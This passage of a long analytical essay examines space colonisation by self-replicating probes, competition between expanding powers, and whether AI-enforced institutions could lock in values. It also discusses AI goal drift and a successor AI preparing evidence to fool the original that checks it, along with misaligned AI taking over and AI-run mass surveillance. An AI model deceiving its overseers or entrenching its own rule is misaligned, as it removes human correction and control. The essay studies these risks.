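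The two models make opposite predictions about the originals, but the originals can't defend themselves effectively in either. In Chen and colleagues' main example, mutants living on raw materials alone grow at a rate of 0.75 per unit of time. If each original at a star destroyed on average 1 per cent of the mutants there per unit of time, after subtracting the mutants' gains from eating originals, 75 originals would be enough to stop the mutants from multiplying. A new mutant would start alone among many probes that could recognise it, so detecting it early would matter more than strength.

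Chen and colleagues advise designers not to link a probe's ability to recognise its own kind with its ability to gather resources. If a probe were designed to stop gathering once it no longer recognised the originals, a single mutation could affect both systems and produce a predator that eats only originals. The total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. The advice suits a designer who wants as many probes as possible, regardless of whose they are. A singleton would care very much about keeping control of its probes, so it would probably accept slower growth in return for a reliable way to shut mutants down.

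Distance would protect some of the original probes for a time. Wiley points out that probes at the edge of an expansion move outwards at full speed, and that predators behind them also have to stop and replicate. The originals might therefore keep the frontier while mutants took over the older settlements. That would last only until the frontier reached the edge of the galaxy, and in the meantime the founder's home would be in the region most at risk.

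### Keeping the instructions intact

Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital error correction could keep an AI's goals unchanged over very long periods. In the simplest form of error correction, a machine stores three copies of a file and compares them regularly. If a bit in one copy differs from the other two, the machine changes it to match them.

If each copy of a bit has a chance p of flipping between checks, the vote gives the wrong value only when at least two of the three copies flip. The chance of exactly two flipping is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance of all three flipping is p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. The table uses a p of one in a million and a file of 10¹⁵ bits, slightly more than the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain.

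| Copies | Chance that a given bit is wrong after the vote | Wrong bits expected in the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in a million | 1 billion |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 0.01 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10²³ | 0.000000035 |

Each extra pair of copies greatly reduces errors and adds very little mass. Checking the copies more often would also help, because fewer bits would flip between checks. Random damage to the instructions therefore seems a weak reason to expect fragmentation.

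The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If a flaw in the comparison program had a one in a billion chance of corrupting all of them at once, adding copies could not bring the risk below one in a billion. Extra copies also would not protect against a saboteur who could reach all of them. Designers could use different hardware and several comparison programs, but they would then have to make sure the different versions agreed.

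### Same code, different conduct

Even a perfect copy might not behave like the original. A mind that runs a star system has to learn, and learning changes it. Two copies that started identical would soon know different things, and after a million years they might have little in common. Designers could prevent this by making the copies unable to learn, but such copies would cope badly with anything their makers hadn't expected.

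In the Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes letting the working AI learn while keeping the original in storage, and reloading the original from time to time to check that the later version still has the same goals. This would catch obvious changes but might miss subtle ones, because the original would have to judge a successor with a million more years of experience, using evidence that the successor might have prepared. The original might also object to changes that its makers would have welcomed.

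Even copies that had hardly changed could come into conflict because their circumstances differed. Suppose two neighbouring copies, 50 light-years apart, both want to protect the same project. The first sees, 50 years late, that the second is building a large laser, and can't tell whether it is a launcher or a weapon. The first builds its own laser as a precaution, and the second sees that 50 years later. They may end up at war even though each is pursuing the shared goal as well as it can.

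Copies with the same goal could also come into conflict over what it means. A rule to protect humans might work well until some settlements contained uploaded minds and others contained people who had redesigned their bodies. Two copies could then disagree about who counted as human, even though the rule's wording had not changed. A centre could settle the question within a few decades for nearby stars, but copies on the far side of the galaxy might act on their own answers for thousands of years before a ruling arrived.

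A goal could also be wrong from the beginning. If an AI seemed to share its founders' aims but had a slightly different goal, exact copying would spread the mistake to every star. The copies might cooperate perfectly, so there would still be one controller, but not the one the founders intended. A flaw that appeared only under rare conditions would be more likely to divide the copies, because it would show up at some stars but not others.

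### Neighbours instead of a capital

A settlement would have practical reasons to act independently of a distant centre. It would get its energy from its own star, so the centre could offer it little except information. Obeying might mean leaving stars unused for a project elsewhere, a large sacrifice that might benefit nobody the settlement would ever meet. Once the settlement had a swarm and defences, the centre couldn't punish it in time.

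Human empires faced similar problems even when messages took only months, and most broke up. But their governors died, and their colonists had children who grew up with local loyalties. A digital mind could govern a settlement indefinitely, and if it had to be replaced, the settlement could restart the stored original instead of training a successor. This would remove one of the main ways human colonies have become separate nations, although a mind that never dies can still change its views.

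A machine empire could also hold together without a capital. If every settlement enforced the same rules on its neighbours, the nearest loyal settlements could respond to a revolt long before a distant centre heard of it. The size of the empire would not affect how quickly they could respond. If defence takes a fifth of the resources that attack does, a rebel's six nearest neighbours could overwhelm it. They would typically be within about seven light-years, and their fleets could arrive within 16 years. If defence takes only a twentieth, defeating the rebel would take 21 loyal systems, which would be within about 11 light-years and could respond within 24 years.

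This is the best argument for unity within a galaxy, because no one would have to govern across 100,000 light-years. It works like the three-way vote, with stars in place of files, and it can fail in the same way. If a persuasive idea or a hidden flaw affected all the settlements in a region, the rebels would be the local majority and would punish the few loyal settlements. Identical designs would make ordinary disagreements less likely, but they would also make a whole region more likely to fail together. The neighbours would also have to risk most of their resources to attack a rebel, and some might prefer to let it go.

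Even this kind of enforcement would probably fail between galaxies. If the settlers of Andromeda abandoned the common rules, a fleet from the Milky Way travelling at 80 per cent of light speed would arrive about 5.6 million years after the revolt began, and would face opponents with the industry of an entire galaxy. The settlers of the two galaxies could stay united for as long as both groups wanted to, but neither could make the other follow the rules.

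## What happens if many powers expand at once

Competing powers could exist from the start of an expansion, if no singleton ever formed, or emerge later, if colonies stopped obeying their founder. Each power would have to decide how much of its resources to use for reaching new stars and how much to keep for its other goals. If the powers that kept nothing back always arrived first, they would end up owning nearly all the stars, and much of the cosmic commons would have been used as fuel.

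### Hanson's wildfire

The best-known model of such a contest is *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). In the model, stars are "oases" in mostly empty space. A small ship, or seed, lands at one and starts a colony, which grows until it has resources R and then spends them on new seeds at a cost of C each. Many seeds die on the way. If A of them must set out for one to arrive, the average number of daughter colonies is

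G = R/(C × A)

Colonists choose how long to stay, how far and how fast to fly, and how heavily to armour their seeds. Staying longer increases R, faster or tougher seeds increase C, and longer flights increase A.

Suppose colonists at the frontier stay at each star for 100 years, and ten of their seeds survive the next flight of 1,000 light-years. Another group leaves each star after 60 years, when it can produce only enough seeds for one to survive. One seed is enough to continue, so the group gains 40 years at every stop. After 100 flights it is 4,000 years ahead, and every star it reaches is empty. Hanson concludes that selection pushes the frontier until G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, equals one. Colonists there move at the highest average speed they can sustain.

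Such colonies would use a lot of resources to make their seeds tougher. If seeds die at a constant rate per light-year and one in a trillion survives the trip, halving the death rate raises that to one in a million. A million tougher seeds would then produce as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones.

Most colonised space would eventually lie far behind the frontier. In Hanson's model, the few colonists left there still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore whatever pays off slowly, which he thought might include most starlight and most of the stars' mass.

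However, even colonists in a great hurry would probably stop to build a swarm of starlight collectors if the swarm could grow 680-fold in five years, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. They would still leave once the swarm stopped growing, and the star would have billions of years of fuel left. Slower colonists could then move in behind them, although a second wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have covered only about half the volume.

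The worst waste would come from launching probes at ever higher speeds. By Sandberg's formula, launching a probe at 99 per cent of light speed takes matter equal to about 7 times the probe's mass, including the probe itself. At 99.9 per cent it takes 22 times, and at 99.99 per cent 71 times. Over a billion light-years, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent saves about 9 million years, but going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent saves only 900,000. A power that wanted to use its galaxies for something would at some point stop adding speed, but one that only wanted to be first would keep using more matter as long as a rival could still beat it.

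### What the result depends on

Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies act independently, and that colonization goes on long enough for selection to determine who leads it. He also assumes that nobody enforces claims to empty stars, so each star goes to whoever lands first. He leaves out differences in how much effort it takes to defend a star afterwards. He calls these assumptions reasonable, but not the only reasonable ones.

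The assumption about property is the most important, because colonists who owned distant stars in advance would have no reason to race for them. In an email discussion of the paper in March 1998, Hanson argued that claims would be hard to enforce because colonists at the frontier are already moving as fast as they can sustain, so the effort needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

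Wei Dai also suggested that a power holding a whole region would feel pressure only at its borders, so the interior might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model. The geometry supports Wei Dai's suggestion. In a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years, the outermost ten light-years contain only 3 per cent of the volume. Ships from deep inside would also take a very long time to catch up with a frontier moving at nearly the speed of light, so using up the interior's resources would help the frontier very little.

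Selection also needs many generations. Sandberg points out that Hanson's colonists make short flights and so have many generations, while probes sent directly to distant galaxies have only a few. If one lineage in a million leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest, it needs about 145 generations to equal them in number. After three generations it would make up only 1.3 in a million. But intelligent colonists needn't wait for selection, because a power that saw a rival pulling ahead could copy it.

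In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the mix of greedy and restrained colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so he didn't treat runaway expansion as inevitable.

### What competition might remove

Colonists could lose things people value as well as fuel. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how competition might remove those things even while civilisation kept advancing. Uploaded minds could increasingly hand over their mental work to specialised modules. If modules without consciousness did the work more efficiently, they might replace conscious minds, leaving an advanced economy that no conscious being enjoys. In a milder version, the minds remain conscious but give up play, art and friendship because these take time away from work. Humour and dance may have helped our ancestors show off their abilities,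 but uploads might have more efficient ways to demonstrate theirs.

Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future wouldn't have to be bad. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming, and no one could have coordinated a worldwide refusal to farm.

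This danger may be greater than it looks today. Many countries keep customs and laws that put them at a disadvantage, and Assadi suggests that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to remove them. Once technology stopped improving, selection would have much longer to act.

He gives three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to a future nobody wants. Independent powers could agree on the same restrictions and enforce them together. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

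Assadi turns this into a minimum probability. Someone should multiply the chance of no world government, the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither. For example, chances of 60, 70 and 50 per cent give 21 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, a person would have to be about 78 per cent confident at each step that the condition would hold, even after the earlier ones had failed. (Assadi would then reduce the figure to allow for the chance of extinction.)

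The true probability could be higher than this minimum, since a world government might exist and do nothing. However, the calculation assumes that competition is certain to take over if all three conditions fail. Even a union of everyone from Earth might not solve the problem permanently, because it would return if the union met an expanding alien civilisation.

### Racing first and enjoying it later

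A power with other goals could keep up with a ruthless rival by expanding exactly as the rival would, then using its stars for those goals once there was nothing left to claim. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. A power that wanted to fill its galaxies with happy people would only need to add instructions to a probe that already carried an AI, star maps and designs for whole industries. The extra data might slow the probe by as little as one part in a trillion. At 80 per cent of light speed, that would delay it by about five days over ten billion light-years, far less than the differences caused by accidents and launch times.

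A power that set resources aside *during* the race would do much worse. Suppose two powers start ten light-years apart, launch the same probes and keep every star they reach first. One puts 60 per cent of its matter into probes and the rest into launching them, so by Sandberg's formula they travel at 80 per cent of light speed. The other builds the same probes but keeps some matter back, leaving less energy for the launch. The points that both powers reach at the same time form a sphere, and the slower power gets only what is inside it. If its speed is a fraction k of its rival's and they start a distance D apart, the radius of the sphere is

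r = kD/(1 − k²)

The table ignores stops along the way and the expansion of space.

| What the slower power does | Its speed | Radius of its territory |
|---|---|---|
| Sets aside 10% | 74.5% of light speed | 71 light-years |
| Sets aside 1% | 79.5% | 870 light-years |
| Sets aside 0.1% | 79.95% | 8,900 light-years |
| Sets aside nothing, but carries the extra instructions | 80%, less one part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

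Even a reserve of 0.1 per cent would confine the slower power to a small part of one galaxy. But if it only carried the instructions, the confining sphere would be about 300 times as wide as the reachable universe, so the two powers would share the universe almost equally.

The reserve would matter less if the powers started much farther apart. With a billion light-years between them, a power that set aside 1 per cent would have a sphere 87 billion light-years in radius, again much larger than the reachable universe.

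A speed limit would also help. If dust stopped everyone from going faster than 70 per cent of light speed, a power could launch the same probes at that limit and still keep 16 per cent of its matter. The ruthless power could burn its own 16 per cent, but its probes would go no faster.

### Holding the territory afterwards

After the race, a power's ability to pursue its own goals would depend on how much it had to devote to defence. If defending a star takes a fifth of the resources needed to attack it, a power facing a rival of equal size could devote 20 per cent of its resources to defence and the other 80 per cent to whatever it liked. Against a rival twice its size, it would need to devote 40 per cent to defence.

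Without defence dominance, two equal powers might fight repeatedly over their stars. In a simple model, each round of fighting divides the stars in proportion to the resources each side used in it. One side uses everything it has, and the other sets aside a fixed share for other purposes.

| Rounds of fighting | Share left after setting aside 1% | Share left after setting aside 10% | Share left with defence dominance |
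|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 26% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost none | 50% |

If a round took 1,000 years, a power that kept back 1 per cent would lose almost everything within 500,000 years, a short time compared with the life of a star. It could instead spend everything on fighting until its rival gave up, but some rivals might never do so.

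### Rivals that can't be copied

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that a power with good values can always do as well as its rivals by copying their methods. The clearest exception is "locusts", powers that value only spreading and consuming resources as fast as possible. An ordinary rival wants to use its galaxies eventually, so burning them sets back its own goals. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and would count that as success. A power with other goals could match its speed only by destroying what it had hoped to use.

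Agreements wouldn't help much either, because a locust wants to burn the resources and so has no reason to sign. They would help two powers that both wanted galaxies to live in. In a race, each could burn 40 per cent of its resources and still end up with half the territory, so both would gain by agreeing on that division beforehand.

Other rivals could also have an advantage:

- A power that refuses to lie or enslave can't copy one that does both. If the most productive workforce consisted of suffering minds, copying it would create the very harm that a decent power wanted to prevent.
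- Biological humans are slow, fragile and expensive to protect. A rival with no one to protect can spend that money on ships.
- A power that doesn't mind what its descendants value can save the cost of keeping their values the same. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion, whatever their merits.

These handicaps would matter most if rivals started close together and could keep gaining speed by spending more resources. If all the powers reached the same top speed and could defend what they held, a power could protect its people and still keep its share.

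It is also unclear why anyone would make a perfect locust. Launching probes takes enormous resources, and whoever launched them would probably want something in return, such as safety, knowledge or a future they liked. Partial locusts seem more likely. A society that valued growth for its own sake a little more than others did might expand a little faster, and its successors might value growth even more.

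A locust universe might still have some value, because building starships and outwitting rivals would take great intelligence. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, there would be a great many conscious beings. But their lives might not be worth living, and they might spend them at war.

### Whether competition could preserve values

In a keynote talk in December 2025, Millidge argued that competition can also create values that people would recognise, since it produced human ones. He gives plankton as evidence that competition doesn't always leave a single winner. Many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere. When one species becomes very common, selection favours ways of countering it in all the others, so rarer species with different methods do better. Biologists call this frequency-dependent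 selection.

On his account, affection and anger evolved partly because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. Affection keeps allies together, and anger makes people punish cheats. Societies later turned such feelings into ideas like honour and justice. Many competing AIs might develop something similar, but only if they had roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, good communication and memories of how others had behaved. They would also need limits on their computing power, because an agent that could calculate the best moment to betray each partner wouldn't need a general rule against betrayal.

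Partners have more reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again, as a standard game shows. Suppose two partners each gain 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a partner who cheats while the other cooperates gains 5. If cheating once ends all future cooperation, cooperating earns at least as many points as cheating only if the chance of playing again after each round is at least 50 per cent.

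Neighbours around one star could easily meet that condition, but colonists at the frontier probably couldn't. Two ships that leave in different directions at close to the speed of light may never meet again. Kindness and honesty would therefore have the best chance in settled regions, where people would have to keep dealing with one another.

Millidge also notes that a power might see no benefit in sending probes to a remote galaxy if it expected them to develop very different values on the way. A power that didn't care about this would send them anyway, so the most distant territory might go to the powers least concerned about what their descendants became.

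Several commenters on the talk thought it too hopeful. One argued that an AI could learn to act like a friend because this was useful, then stop as soon as it wasn't. Another pointed out that cooperation among machines needn't include humans, and a third noted that humans have cooperated with one another while treating other animals very badly. Millidge mostly agreed with a commenter who said that no natural force reliably produces goodness. He replied that competition can produce goodness and sometimes has, but accepted that machines might cooperate without including humans. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect variety and bargaining than kindness.

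### Waste or a stable division

What many powers would be left with depends most on two physical questions: whether spending more resources keeps making probes faster, and how easily someone can take a settled star.

| | Settled stars are cheap to hold | Settled stars are easy to take |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone soon reaches the same top speed** | Little waste, and the first owners keep their shares | A fairly cheap race, then a permanent arms race |
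| **More resources keep buying speed** | A wasteful race, then a stable division | Waste throughout, and powers with other goals lose nearly everything |

Between galaxies, a stable division seems more likely than the wildfire expansion Hanson describes, because dust and braking probably limit speed and defenders probably have the advantage. Between neighbouring stars, keeping a small reserve could make a power both slower and less safe.

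A stable division would also protect the locusts' share. If a tenth of the first probes belonged to locusts, and all probes travelled equally fast and could defend what they reached, locusts would end up with about a tenth of the galaxies. The other powers couldn't take those galaxies from them, so they would have to stop the locusts from launching probes in the first place.

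## Whether the first settlers' values would last

If settled stars take few resources to hold, the first owners might keep their shares for billions of years, but their values could change many times in that period. For example, a founder might want a galaxy full of happy people, and its later rulers might want something the founder would have hated.

Finnveden and colleagues say that global value lock-in occurs when an event greatly narrows the range of values that powerful actors might end up with. Afterwards, all of them hold values from this much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt values from outside it. The effect must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever, and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

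The definition therefore concerns how much uncertainty remains about the future. A society could change its laws and rulers every decade and still meet the definition, as long as the changes stayed within a narrow range. Finnveden and colleagues judge this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. That observer would know far more than anyone alive, so lock-in could happen without anybody noticing.

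Two other definitions of lock-in are stricter in different ways. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes it as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. According to *what is lock in*, Riedel had earlier defined it as an AI singleton whose values never change.

### Three test cases

If a dictator rules every inhabited star and never changes course, this may not be lock-in by Ord's definition, because the dictator could still change things. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats rulers who could change course but won't as a central case of lock-in, and the definition based on uncertainty includes them. But if even a very well-informed observer couldn't tell whether the dictator would relent, lock-in hasn't happened yet, and the seizure of power has only made some futures more likely than others.

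A constitution that prescribes its own revision is harder to classify. If citizens can amend anything by vote and an AI guarantees that the votes take place, the procedure is permanent but its results are not fixed. If only priests of one religion can propose amendments, the text might change every century while the values behind it stayed much the same. MacAskill counts a recipe for changing one's values as part of those values, so the classification depends on how widely the recipe's results could vary.

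Two blocs might also divide the galaxy and each keep its own values permanently. Only two sets of values would remain, so this would be global value lock-in without a singleton, which Riedel's earlier definition rules out. But a permanent border alone wouldn't lock in the blocs' values, because ideas could still cross it and convert one of them.

The broad definition of lock-in does not distinguish a ruler's rash decision from the settled conclusion of a society that has thought for a thousand years, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. It also includes human extinction.

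### Why lock-in might be possible

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. One reason was that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail. It argues that very stable institutions are feasible, which is a weaker claim than that anyone will build one. The argument has four premises:

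1. People can build an AI that holds a complex goal.
2. They can preserve that AI and consult it later, unchanged.
3. AI systems loyal to the goal can enforce it.
4. No outside power or accident can stop them.

A written text is a poor way to store a goal. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen goal, which is known as the alignment problem. But Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of the solution. The AI needn't be smarter than humans, and a dominant power could ban rival systems, so it could use an AI that was slow and expensive to check, which a power racing against rivals couldn't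 do.

On the second premise, error correction can keep a stored AI intact, but the AIs that do the work have to learn, which might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose having AIs that learn little supervise those that learn a lot. For major decisions, the institution would wake several fresh copies of the original AI, explain the case to each in a different order, and compare their verdicts. If the copies disagreed, it would choose an imperfect but safe option and avoid the question in future. They are less sure of the first two premises than of the others, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

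The third premise relies on replacing people with loyal machines. Regimes often fall because soldiers or officials change sides, which such machines wouldn't do. A regime could also have an AI watch each person full-time. In 2022, eight graphics chips that together may match the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. After two decades at that rate, the cost would be about $19 trillion a year, less than a fifth of today's output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant power would need that much surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for regions it didn't yet govern.

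Natural disasters bear on the fourth premise. Ord has estimated the natural risk to humanity's survival at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give a civilisation a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Machines should do better, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power. Leaving aside aliens, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

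### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill turns these premises into a procedure. He imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants to make some constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

1. Its leaders train an AI to understand the constitution, which could be very complex, and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. They give the AI the power to enforce it. The AI might run the state itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AI, and stop anyone from building robots that don't obey.
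3. They store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
4. From time to time, they reload the original to check the AIs that have been learning on the job.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed within a few years about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. Stored founders would settle disputes only if there were a single founder or a rule for breaking ties.

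The second step is the hardest to complete. As long as some soldiers are human, or someone else controls some of the robots, the constitution depends on people who may change their minds. An alliance would also have to trust whichever member built the AI.

### Long lives, designed successors and edited minds

MacAskill describes three other ways for values to last. The first is immortality, through digital minds or medicine that stops ageing. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg estimating that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a long life would preserve a ruler's values only if something else prevented coups and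 invasions.

People could also choose the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs, whose designers will decide what they prefer, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then do without mass surveillance, because the subjects would sincerely approve of the regime. Free societies might lock in their values without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who gave their children exactly the moral standards of the day would stop that progress.

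The third way is for people to edit themselves. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove loyalty by making it irreversible. The practice might spread well beyond fanatics if communities expected everyone to adopt an unshakeable disgust for whatever the community condemned. Some edits would also be self-protecting, because people who chose to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, would no longer want to undo the change.

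None of these methods needs a singleton, but each needs something else to work when there are rivals.

| Method | What it needs in a multipolar world |
|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | The state keeps its territory |
| AI-enforced treaty | Each side can check what the other's military AIs will obey |
| Immortal rulers | They survive both their rivals and their own subjects |
| Designed successors | They are about as capable as the neighbours' successors |
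| Self-editing | The people who edit themselves keep their power |
| A ban on unsettling ideas or inventions | Rivals adopt the ban too, or can't exploit it |

A singleton has the clearest advantage in maintaining a ban, because it has no neighbours to threaten it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Neighbours can also change a society without threatening it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

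A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether immortal powers with conflicting values would fight until natural selection determined whose values survived. That seems right if territory is easy to take, in which case the first settlers' values would last only if they helped in war. But if territory is easy to defend, each power could keep its values for as long as it liked. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also distinguishes these two routes to stable values. A power could take over and freeze its values, or competition could make the fittest values the most common. Under the definition based on uncertainty, the second route would be lock-in only if the winning values hadn't been predictable from the start.

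### What expansion adds

Expansion protects values partly through distance. Rebels in one galaxy could do little about the others for millions of years, whereas rebels who seize the capital of an empire on Earth control all of it within days. Finnveden and colleagues count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups send settlers in different directions and can never be coordinated again. Settlers from a single power could carry the same rules for resolving any differences that had arisen by the time two branches met.

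Replicators also let the senders choose a colony's values before it exists. A probe would build its AIs from a stored description, so the first rulers of a galaxy could have exactly the goals the senders picked.

However, the senders could claim territory first and decide what to do with it after the launch. MacAskill suggests that probes could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for further instructions. If distances double every 12 billion years, a signal sent within about 48 billion years could still reach a galaxy now a billion light-years away. For a galaxy now 10 billion light-years away, the deadline would be about 9 billion years.

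But the probes would need some way to recognise a genuine instruction, such as a secret code. The launch would then commit the probes to obeying whoever holds the code. Anyone who stole it could redirect every galaxy still within range, so this plan gives up some of the protection that distance would otherwise provide.

### When the decisive moment would come

At least three events could settle whose values last. One is the arrival of AI powerful enough to speed up its own development. MacAskill expects the resulting burst of progress to leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest. It would also give rulers a reason to secure their position quickly, because years of upheaval might otherwise remove them from power.

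Another is the first large industry powered by the Sun, because it could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent wealth. Stone's guesses gave the contest for Earth more weight than the one for the Sun, which supports the first moment over the second. The last candidate is the first launch to other stars, because almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system.

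These moments might come close together. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an exchange with readers in April 2026, Fin Moorhouse said that advanced AI and automated factories could make expansion into space a matter of decades rather than centuries or millennia. Powerful AI still seems the most likely of the three to be decisive, since whoever controls it may also decide who gets the Sun and who may launch. If several powers remain intact after that period, the later contests will decide the outcome.

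The decisive moment could even come before anyone can make values permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this view, the framers of the American Constitution might already have shaped the far future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their ideals into AI-enforced institutions.

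However, longer and longer periods of security aren't enough. If h(t) is the risk of losing power at time t, the chance of still holding it at time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The chance that the first settlers' values survive can stay above zero forever only if the risk of losing them, added up over all future time, is finite. This requires the risk to fall faster than 1/t, where t is time. The table applies this to a series of leaders, each in power twice as long as the last.

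| Periods completed | Years in power | Survival if each period has a 10% risk | Survival if the risk starts at 10% and halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 17% | 81% |
| 27 | 1.3 billion | 6% | 81% |

In the third column, each period carries the same 10 per cent risk but is twice as long as the one before. The leaders therefore become safer every year, but they still almost certainly fall in the end. To last, they would have to make each period safer than the one before, despite its being twice as long.

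### Would the effects wash out?

An action's effects "wash out" by a certain date if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to how good things are after that. Many people expect this to happen to nearly everything anyone does now. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a debater called Robin argues for this view by pointing out that values about gender, family, work and religion have all changed a great deal, and he expects them to keep changing even without AI.

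In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. In a later essay, MacAskill relies less on historical patterns and more on the causes of change. He uses the comparison of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He argues that societies have changed because people died, inventions upset the existing order and foreigners invaded, and that advanced technology could end all three.

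Hanson replies that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values change, as do those of individual people during their lives. Software can also last for ever, but people keep altering it and it tends to decay. These examples are good evidence that long life isn't enough, but weaker evidence against using a stored original that an institution can restart, because no firm has ever been able to bring back its founders and ask whether it has strayed from their aims. An old program also usually decays because the systems around it change, and a power that controlled everything could keep those systems as they were.

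People who expect most effects to fade over time often make an exception for extinction, which would clearly last. MacAskill doubts that extinction is so different. He thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species on Earth would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. He also puts the chance that aliens would settle this region if no civilisation from Earth did at around 50 per cent. If both chances were even, the region would have only a one in four chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here, which is the same kind of effect as changing whose values prevail.

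This is a fair reply to anyone who treats extinction as a special case, but it doesn't show that people can tell which lasting changes would be improvements. In the April 2026 exchange, a reader doubted that actions today could matter for millions of years. Moorhouse agreed that the claim is contentious and said he wasn't confident of it, but he thought it plausible enough to affect what people should work on.

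Alignment might also prove too unreliable to fix any goal. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if people keep building stronger AI without solving this problem, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world, so human politics would not carry on as before. The settlers' values might then last very well, even though their makers did not choose them. But if the AI's own goals kept shifting, nothing would be locked in, at least until it learned to stabilise them.

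Rulers might prefer to keep their options open, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution that they couldn't later change themselves. But MacAskill argues that power is useful whatever someone values, and that a liberal who declined to make liberal values permanent would risk a fascist takeover later. He gives many examples of rulers who tried to stamp out opposing beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. These examples show that rulers often want lock-in, though the English case also shows that a single succession could completely undo it.

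New knowledge could unsettle a goal that nobody wanted to change. Suppose the founders told their AI to fill the galaxy with happiness, and scientists later found that the word covered two states of mind that rarely occur together. The AI would have to choose between them without guidance from the original instruction. An institution could avoid such problems by banning the research that leads to them or, at the extreme, by stopping all progress. That might work for millions of years on Earth, but a society that stopped before it learned to cross space would die with the planet. It's also possible that everyone who thinks about ethics for long enough reaches similar conclusions. In that case, the first settlers' values would matter little unless the settlers had forbidden their successors to think about ethics.

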